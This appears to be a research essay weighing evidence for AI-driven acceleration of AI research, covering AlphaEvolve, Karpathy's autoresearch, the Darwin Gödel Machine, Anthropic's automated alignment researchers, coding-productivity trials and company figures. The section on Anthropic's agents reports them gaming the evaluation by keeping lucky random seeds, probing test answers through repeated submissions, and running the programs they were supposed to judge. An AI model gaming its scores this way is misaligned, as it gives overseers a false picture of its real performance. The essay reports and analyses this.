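The simplest explanation for the absence of a public case is that no case exists. If research use of AI agents on the scale OpenAI had reached by August 2026 is only months old, several generations of AI have hardly had time to build on one another.

A company may also have part of a case that it has not published. Toner and colleagues note that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, and that outsiders depend on patchy, voluntary disclosures. They think an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside the company. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic shows that some important evidence already exists but is not public.

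The chance of non-publication makes the absence less informative. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that a completed case becomes public. In the first example, the fast model's chance of a public case falls from 10% to 5%, and the slow model's from 2% to 1%. The probabilities of seeing nothing become 0.95 and 0.99, and the fast model ends up at 49.0% instead of 47.9%. The effect is much larger after the 2030 deadline:

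| Chance of a completed case (fast model / slow model) | Chance that a completed case becomes public | Probability of the fast model after seeing no case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 2% | 100% | 47.9% |
| 10% / 2% | 50% | 49.0% |
| 70% / 5% | 100% | 24.0% |
| 70% / 5% | 50% | 40.0% |

The chance of publication probably depends on what happened. A company whose AI was improving unusually quickly would have more to hide from competitors, which would further weaken the inference from no public case to no case at all. But the products of a very large intelligence explosion would be difficult to hide for long. The absence of a public case is therefore better evidence against a huge, completed explosion than against a partial one inside a single company.

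A third possibility is that we can see the progress but can't separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. Benchmark scores don't solve the problem either, because they may not reflect how far companies have automated their research (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*).

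A complete record from one company could also miss the loop, because part of it may run through other companies. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to another 0.7 units at that company and, through published ideas, shared tools or staff who change jobs, 0.5 units at the other. Neither company amplifies improvements on its own, because 0.7 is below one, but each unit leads to 1.2 more across the pair, so improvements amplify there. Burtsev shows that this can happen across a whole research community.

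### Borrowed cases: ordinary technology and population growth

Sceptics often point out that feedback is common and rarely leads to runaway acceleration. Teachers train other teachers, and companies reinvest profits from their inventions in further research. Cunningham and colleagues note that a loose definition of recursive self-improvement would fit almost any technology. They report that feedback in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has been well below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

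These examples show that feedback alone does not imply an explosion. They are less useful for predicting what happens if a technology supplies its own researchers. A faster chip helps engineers design the next one, but they still have to decide what to build. A company is a particularly poor comparison, because it does a tiny fraction of the world's research and competitors can copy its discoveries. Humanity as a whole is a closer match, since more technology once meant more people to invent things.

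The economist Michael Kremer built a model of this process in 1993. It assumes that better technology led mainly to more people, with little lasting increase in output per person, and that more people had more ideas. Suppose food output is A × L^α, where A is technology, L is population and α is below one because land is limited. If population always grows until food per person returns to subsistence, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 1/(1 − α)% more people. With an α of 0.5, that is 2%. If technology also grows at a rate proportional to population, then so does population:

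dL/dt = k × L²

If a population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's model of ever-faster computers. Kremer tested this against population estimates going back to 1 million BC. He found that the growth rate had risen roughly in line with the population, as *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* recounts.

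But the early data are very poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He found that a one-off jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration. The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed another alternative, in which hunting, farming and industry each had their own exponential growth rate, over a hundred times faster than the last.

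A commenter who replied at length to Garfinkel accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show acceleration, since even a 1.5-fold error in the population of AD 1 could change the result. The commenter still thought that three exponentials fit poorly to the better data after 1500, despite having more adjustable parameters. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* judges the long-run record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems fair, and a record this ambiguous is too weak to calibrate a model of AI.

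Even with perfect population data, we would not know whether the same process works in AI. Kremer's trend would have reached infinity in the early twenty-first century, but as people grew richer they had fewer children, and population growth slowed. The loop failed because extra output no longer produced extra people, not because ideas had run out. In AI, the corresponding step depends on things like chips, electricity and experiments, which we can't learn about from ancient population figures.

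### What one completed case would leave open

A completed case from AI itself would be much better evidence, but it would still cover only one company using particular methods. If progress accelerated for two years and then faded, several ceilings that Ord lists could explain it, including the limits of neural networks, silicon chips or the available training data. Burtsev's model allows for several separate bursts of acceleration, because each new scientific approach opens up improvements that researchers eventually exhaust. In one simulation with illustrative parameters, the loop amplifies itself only temporarily, yet AI reaches general human-level ability in about 13 years instead of 24.

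A burst could also end because AI had improved only one part of the process. If training a model involves two calculations that use equal amounts of compute, and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, the total only falls by about half. Progress would then stall until AI could also improve the other calculation. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". We might not be able to tell the pause after a spurt from a permanent slowdown until the next spurt began.

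The choice of measure could also change the apparent result. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Elo is logarithmic, so the same improvement looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. METR's time horizon doesn't cover every ability. A model that never failed on the kinds of tasks in the test would have an infinite time horizon, but it could still be bad at learning new skills or having original ideas.

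Finally, one case might not settle how quickly skill at AI research carries over to other work. Toner and colleagues report that some workshop participants thought an AI that could automate AI research would obviously be good at most other things. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before it could do much in fields such as medicine or manufacturing.

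## Published systems in which AI improved AI training or its own code

In each of the four best-documented public cases, AI improved one small part of the process that makes AI. One system sped up low-level code that Google uses to train Gemini, another tuned the training of a small language model, and a third rewrote the software around a fixed model. In the fourth case, a team of AI agents researched how to supervise stronger models. The researchers described their set-ups in enough detail to show fairly exactly what the AI did and what people did for it.

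### Faster training code for Gemini

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve computer programs. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a function that scores any version of the program. A loop then runs without further help:

1. The system takes earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
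2. A language model proposes an edit. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies many ideas quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplies a better one.
3. The system runs the edited program on easy tests and, if it does well, on harder ones.
4. The new version goes into the database with its score, and later edits can build on it.

The most relevant result is a faster kernel, a low-level program that runs on AI chips, for multiplying matrices during Gemini's training. Large matrices have to be split into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shape and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing tile sizes. Engineers collected matrix shapes from real use, scored candidate rules on half of them and kept the other half for a final check. The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had written, and it cut Gemini's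 total training time by 1%. The search took days. Engineers would have needed several months, or "weeks" according to the announcement that came with the paper, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

A 23% speed-up cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%. If that saved 1% of training time, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5%.

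Suppose changes to the training code cut training time by another 1% with each new generation of Gemini. After ten generations, training would take 90.4% of the original time (0.99^10), making it about 11% faster. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, ordinary progress produces the same gain in just over a month.

The constant 1% is only an assumption. Ten rounds would cut training time by 2% in total if each saving were half the previous one, and by 73% if each were one and a half times the previous one. Novikov and colleagues measured only the first round, which is the same in every scenario.

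For the loop to continue, Google would also have to use the saved time to build a better model, and that model would have to improve AlphaEvolve. Some evidence supports the second step. When Novikov and colleagues restricted AlphaEvolve to a single small model, it did worse at finding new ways to multiply matrices. They describe the gains to AlphaEvolve's own infrastructure and models as moderate so far, and say each cycle takes months.

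AlphaEvolve also improved the computing that AI research depends on. An early version found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Once deployed, the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise have sat idle. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, although other design software later found the same inefficiency independently.

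According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next generation of chips by May 2026. The system had also found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a job that had previously taken months of human effort. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, though this gain is hard to interpret without knowing how well Klarna had already optimised the model. The update did not include a new figure for Gemini's training time, which would have been the most useful number for this report.

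### Seven hundred trials on a small language model

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, ran a similar loop on a much smaller target. He had already written and carefully tuned nanochat, a program for training a language model about as capable as GPT-2. His new system, autoresearch, let a coding agent try to improve nanochat.

In Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent edits a single file of training code, trains a small model for about five minutes, and keeps the change only if the score improves. The data preparation and scoring code are locked so that results stay comparable, and the agent reads the record of earlier experiments before choosing what to try next (Schmid, *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*). Karpathy chose the score and wrote the instructions.

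Over two days, the agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied them all to a larger model, with 24 layers instead of 12. Together they cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. One change added a scaling factor that Karpathy had overlooked in the attention calculation.

The test on a larger model matters because so many trials are bound to produce some flukes. If a useless change had a 2% chance of looking helpful, 700 useless changes would yield about 14 apparent gains. Flukes would probably have achieved nothing on the larger model, so at least some of the improvements must be real. But the step up in scale was small. Kahn (2026) notes in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the larger model was still fairly small, and that the training code for leading models is orders of magnitude longer than the 630 lines the agent worked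 on.

The agent's 11% gain was also smaller than one people had just made by switching nanochat to a different training dataset, which cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, or 27%. The agent could not change the dataset. Comparisons like this are more informative than the agent's gain alone. METR (2026) treats both AlphaEvolve and autoresearch as anecdotes, and sees more promise in public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. These contests have a record of human progress to compare the agents with.

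Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of automated search methods that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years. If they were right, we would learn little about takeoff from the experiment, because AutoML has not set off an obvious acceleration in that time. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, since his agent could write any code and learn from its previous experiments. The missing scaling factor gives this reply some support, because the code had no setting for it, and a search that only adjusts existing settings would not have found it.

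The agent was not improving itself, because it ran on a much more capable model than the one it was training, and nothing it discovered went back into that larger model. Karpathy nevertheless predicted that every leading laboratory would adopt the method, with groups of agents tuning small models and applying the best ideas to larger ones.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible to find for realistic AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes instead of requiring a proof.

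The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a simple coding agent built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies its performance logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the modified agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The idea is that an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself, because rewriting an agent is a programming task.

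After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench problems, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer might have tried many of the changes, such as replacing a specific passage instead of a whole file, or making several attempts at a problem and asking a model to choose the best.

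The improvement was larger on the 50 Polyglot problems used during the search, from 14% to 38%. Nearly a third of that gain disappeared on the full test. A drop like this is expected when a system tries many variants and keeps the one that scores highest, because the winner is usually a bit lucky as well as good.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, so improved agents never used their new skills in the next round. Its scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off, and it ended up behind the full system. This comparison is the most direct evidence of recursion in any of these cases, because it shows that the improved agents produced better improvements. It does not show whether the feedback was strong enough to sustain itself.

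The main limit on this loop is that the underlying model never changes. The agent's code determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and how many attempts it gets, but cannot give the model new knowledge or make it reason better. Once the agent has fixed easy problems, such as a clumsy editing tool, more of the remaining failures come from bugs that the model doesn't understand. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model's capabilities limit the whole system.

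They tested what happened when they switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| SWE-bench score | Original agent code | Evolved agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The newer model was no better than the old one with the original code, but it was almost ten points better with the evolved code. Better models and better agent code seem to make each other more valuable, so a loop that improved both might make considerably more progress than this one did. Zhang and colleagues leave that for future work because training a model takes so much computing power. Even with a fixed model, one SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

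People had also set in advance the procedure for choosing which agents to modify. Later systems have started to relax this. *Hyperagents*, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes briefly, lets the system edit its procedure for making modifications. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges an agent by how well its descendants perform as a group. This makes sense because an agent with a mediocre score might still be a good starting point. But a better search is still limited by the model that carries it out.

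### Agents on an open alignment problem

The most impressive result came from a study Anthropic published in April 2026, in which Claude agents worked on a harder kind of task, training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. Researchers care about this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, because humans may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are.

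Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong student would score 80% if it learned from correct answers. A PGR of 0.23 means the student reaches 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%.

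Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and got a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The agents came up with their own ideas, trained models, analysed the results and shared their findings on a common forum.

The comparison favored the agents. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents began their five days of work after the humans had finished their seven, and could use the code for the humans' methods from the start. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The humans were also tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The result is good evidence that agents can make fast, cheap progress on this sort of problem, but not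 that one agent is worth four researchers, even though the agents' 0.97 is about four times the humans' 0.23.

Before the agents started, people also chose the problem and the score, built the datasets, and tried to remove any patterns that would let the agents cheat. They gave each agent a different research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, made slower progress, and finished with a lower score.

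The agents still cheated, in ways the researchers had not predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept whichever version scored best by chance. Others worked out the correct answer to a test question by changing one prediction and checking whether the score went up. In the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues admit that unlimited submissions effectively made their test data part of the development process.

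They therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. Both worked on mathematics, but only the best one worked on coding. So cheating doesn't fully explain the 0.97, though that score probably overstates how well the method would do on fresh data.

When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by only half a point, which was within the noise. The agents had developed their methods on Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, which are small enough to train in under two hours. Wen and colleagues made only one attempt on Sonnet, using a method that had scored 0.78 on the small models rather than the one that had scored 0.97. They suspect that they failed to draw out what the larger model knew. I wouldn't conclude that the agents' ideas can't work at scale, but a very high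 score on small models doesn't guarantee an improvement on a production model.

### The cases against the five-part test

| Part of the test | AlphaEvolve | Karpathy's agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Anthropic's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI did a documented share of the work on a successor | Partly: one rule in Gemini's training code | No: the small model was not the agent's successor | Yes, for the agent's code | No: Claude itself did not improve |
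| More than one generation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Other inputs recorded | For the kernel, but not for Gemini as a whole | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Gains reached general capability | No | No | No: programming only | No |
| Outsiders can check | Not the Gemini figures | Yes | Yes | Yes, except the production trial |

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to a reference case, because general capability is the only criterion it doesn't meet. Even so, it would be hard to calibrate a takeoff model with its results, because a benchmark score can't rise above 100% however fast the agent is improving. The system also started from a deliberately basic agent, so improvements were probably unusually easy to find in the early rounds.

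AlphaEvolve is the only case in which AI improved the training of a leading general-purpose model, but only Google has the data, and the reduction in training time was small. None of the four publications reports AI training a better general model that then trained a still better one.

### Why these loops are easy to close and hard to extrapolate from

An automatic score lets the loop run without a person judging each result, and small models let each round finish quickly. Karpathy's agent could run about 12 experiments an hour. If each of its 700 trials had needed a three-month training run, running them one after another would have taken 175 years. Running them all at once would have required 700 times as much computing power, and computing power for experiments may already be a bottleneck. AI companies therefore have to test most ideas on something smaller or simpler than the model they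 want to improve.

How well the results carry over depends mainly on how closely the test matches the real target. AlphaEvolve's test was a close match because it measured the speed of the actual kernel on Google's chips, with matrix shapes from real use. Its changes also could affect only how quickly the chips did the multiplication, not the answer. Wen and colleagues' test was a looser match because they used two small models as a stand-in for a much larger one. Karpathy's experiment falls somewhere between the two.

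This suggests that speeding up the code that trains a model will be much easier for AI than discovering how to make the model wiser or more original. A speedup can be measured in seconds, but nobody has an automatic score for wisdom or originality. Agents that optimise a poor substitute score may just learn to exploit it, as the Anthropic agents did.

Headline figures also tend to leave out the time people spend setting up the loop. Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement says that most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking (2026)*, which looked at how experts used the system, found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.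 A takeoff model that counted only the work inside the loop would make research look far more automated than it is.

However, these results probably understate what AI could do now. AlphaEvolve's 2025 results came from Gemini 2.0, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both several generations old. Newer models might find larger gains in the same code or take over some of the test design. The best way to find out would be to repeat one of these experiments with each new model, using the same starting code and computing budget, much as Anthropic does with its recurring code-speedup test.

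## Trials and field studies of AI coding assistance

Apart from these loops, AI also helps AI research by speeding up programmers. The leading companies reveal little about how they measure this, so most of the studies that outsiders can inspect cover programmers elsewhere. Estimates in these studies range from a slowdown to a thirteenfold speed-up. AI improved a lot between studies, and the studies also measure quite different things.

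### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

Early trials usually gave everyone the same task. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) tested 96 Google engineers this way in *How much does AI impact development speed?* and estimated that AI cut their time on the task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. A shared task makes results easy to compare, but it may not resemble programmers' usual work on code they already know well.

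METR tried to measure AI's effect on normal work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they were free to work without AI.

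The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer). After the trial, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues also think that AI could add little because the developers already knew their projects so well, and that it missed unwritten conventions in codebases averaging over a million lines.

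The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, because the models used are several generations old. The developers' misperception of it matters more. They predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, but still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic's staff survey, the source of the fourfold uplift figure, relies on the same kind of judgement.

### Developers who won't work without AI

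METR started a larger trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and over 800 tasks. AI now cut task time by 18% for the ten developers from the original trial, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it cut task time by 4% (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

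Neither result rules out zero effect, but METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by then and that the trial underestimated how much. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held some tasks back because they might have had to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

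Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer keeps the three tasks that benefit most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. As AI improves, developers might keep more tasks out, and the measured saving could then stay flat while the true saving rose.

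METR had cut the trial's pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

A newer design avoids most of these problems by letting everyone use AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had to give up AI or choose which tasks to submit. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. However, the result covers just one task, and AI does best on tasks like this one that can be scored quickly and automatically.

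### Why self-reports run high

Surveys give larger estimates of AI's benefits than trials do. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. The median estimate was that the same tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. Three differently worded questions about how much more useful AI made their work overall produced medians between 1.4-fold and twofold.

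Even the answers to the value questions may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of those questions. METR could look at public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

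Records of what people did with AI avoid only some of these problems. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model estimate how long the work would have taken without the agent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These are best read as rough upper limits, because people use AI for tasks it does well and for work they would otherwise have skipped. For one staff member, work that would otherwise have been skipped made up about 47% of the estimated time in a small sample.

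### More code than finished software

Field studies can follow many more people for longer. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

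That comparison also reflects everything else that changed at the company, so he and his colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after taking up AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. This gave a more cautious estimate of a 1.46-fold increase. The gain was about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and grew over months of use. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, but these methods probably understate an effect that keeps growing. Because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, the evidence that AI helped is stronger than the evidence for how much it helped.

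The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, which is reassuring about obvious failures. But people can only reverse mistakes they notice, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

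Pull requests are an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through to the release of finished software. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI undetected. The estimates below combine three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work independently.

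| Output | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits came with only a 30% increase in releases. The figures are averages of individual percentage changes, so someone who went from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who went from 100 to 200. Each release may also contain more than it used to, which a simple count would miss. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in app marketplaces. Across four marketplaces combined, the number of new apps rose, but people's use of new apps in their first three months did not.

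Code review seems to be an important bottleneck. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies and found that AI raised coding productivity without a matching rise in software output. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. The company that He and colleagues studied avoided this bottleneck by handing much of its review to AI. A bottleneck in one year's data may therefore disappear the next, though perhaps with a loss of quality that nobody has measured yet.

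### From typing speed to research progress

These results conflict less than they seem to, because writing code is only the start of a longer process. A programmer who produces more lines still has to explain the task to the AI, check its work and fix it. In METR's 2025 trial, tasks took longer with AI, even though Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code on them. Finishing more tasks doesn't automatically produce more software, because someone has to review the changes, make them work together and decide that the result is ready. Research also requires an idea worth testing, chips to test it on, which may be in short supply, and someone to interpret the result.

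Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If a fraction p of the time becomes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster. The four hours of coding shrink to 24 minutes, but the other four hours are unchanged. The day's work now takes 4.4 hours, which is about 1.8 times faster overall (8/4.4). If coding were 80% of the day, the same tenfold gain would make the work about 3.6 times faster.

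This assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. But people do more of the tasks that have become faster, and METR (2026) shows that this produces three different measures of uplift. Consider a person who used to write four documents and four pull requests a day, spending an hour on each. AI then lets them write pull requests ten times faster. They still split their time equally between the two, and now produce four documents and 40 pull requests a day. Suppose the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, as in one of METR's examples.

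| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old tasks | 8 hours / 4.4 hours | 1.8 |
| Value of the day's work | √(4 × 40) / √(4 × 4) | 3.2 |
| Time saved on the new tasks | 44 hours / 8 hours | 5.5 |

All three numbers describe the same person using the same tool. Someone who estimates how long today's work would have taken without AI will answer 5.5, even though the work is only 3.2 times as valuable. This helps explain why respondents to METR's survey gave higher answers for speed than for value.

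The value figure depends heavily on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. The square-root formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, but Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of only 0.25 between AI's output and human effort in software production. At that value, the person in the example would get about twice as much done, instead of 3.2 times as much. Nobody has measured whether substitution is easier or harder in research than in software production.

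To estimate how one researcher's uplift affects research as a whole, Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays fixed, an uplift of 1.8 speeds up research about 1.4-fold, and an uplift of 3.2 speeds it up about 1.9-fold. Doubling research speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. The formula treats labour and compute as fairly good substitutes, so the gains would be smaller if compute limits research more than the formula assumes.

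A trial in social science suggests that the last step can be slow. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers gave two months of Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. Over six months, they started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but didn't submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper. The contrast between the groups was also fairly weak, because the control group could use AI too. For example, 25% of the control group used it to clean data, compared with 34% of those with free access.

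### What a takeoff model could use

These studies are most relevant to how much a more capable AI raises research effort. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for that increase was about 15% per ECI point. A single comparison of work with and without AI can't show whether AI reaches this threshold. That requires comparing two models of known capability on the same work, which METR's fixed-task pilot begins to do.

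A 1.8-fold speed-up would be about 16% per ECI point if the two models in the pilot were four points apart, but only 6% if they were ten points apart. The pilot measured people's working time, however, and Greenblatt's formula would reduce the 16% to about 8% for research as a whole. A single optimisation task isn't enough to establish the speed-up per point, but METR could repeat the experiment with other tasks and with each new model, which would be a much better basis for forecasts than a staff survey. Coding studies provide little evidence about the other terms in the equations, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find or whether AI labour can replace experiment compute.

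Staff at a leading AI company may well gain more from coding tools than the people in these studies. They can use new models before anyone else and have had more time to learn to use the tools. Much of their code is also probably recent, which may help. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones. AI companies can also benefit from internal tools without finding customers for them. If an engineer makes training more efficient, the company benefits as soon as it uses the new code.

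Other differences point the opposite way. AI researchers may spend much of their time choosing experiments and waiting for results, which faster coding does little to shorten. Kwa's working assumption, based on asking people what seemed reasonable, is that they spend half their time coding. Mistakes can also do more damage than in ordinary software. A bug in an app might annoy some users until someone fixes it, but a subtle bug in a training run could waste weeks of computing time or lead researchers to abandon a good idea.

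## Company figures on how much of the work AI does

To learn how much AI helps the people who build it, outsiders mostly depend on what AI companies choose to publish, because studies of programmers at other companies can't show this. In June 2026, Anthropic published six figures in *When AI builds itself*. Two are about code, one comes from a staff survey, and three are about how well Claude handles particular kinds of research work. They suggest that AI is doing much more of the work than it used to, but none measures how much faster Anthropic's models are improving as a result.

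### Most of the code, and eight times as much of it

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracking has gaps and the remaining lines include some that no person wrote by hand. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

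AI can write a large share of the code without making engineers much more productive. An October 2025 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, included a guess that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value.

Output per engineer has risen too. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Anthropic also gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another, which matters a little because output was flat until the end of 2024 and then rose during 2025. The figure is a mean, so a few people who run many agents could account for much of the increase, although Anthropic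 attributes the figure to "the typical engineer".

The two figures are only loosely consistent. If engineers merge eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the 20% it doesn't write is 1.6 times everything they used to merge. Engineers are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than before, and one employee reported not having written any for about five months. Anthropic's tracking therefore probably misses a good deal of AI-written code. Even if Claude's true share were 90%, engineers would still be writing 0.8 times as much code by hand as they used to merge.

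People disagree about how good AI-written code is. Many, though not all, Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. *My picture of the present in AI* argues that AI-written code is generally sloppier and less reliable, and that often nobody really understands how it works. These flaws may be tolerable in research, where experiments tend to be small and self-contained.

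### Three tests of research skill

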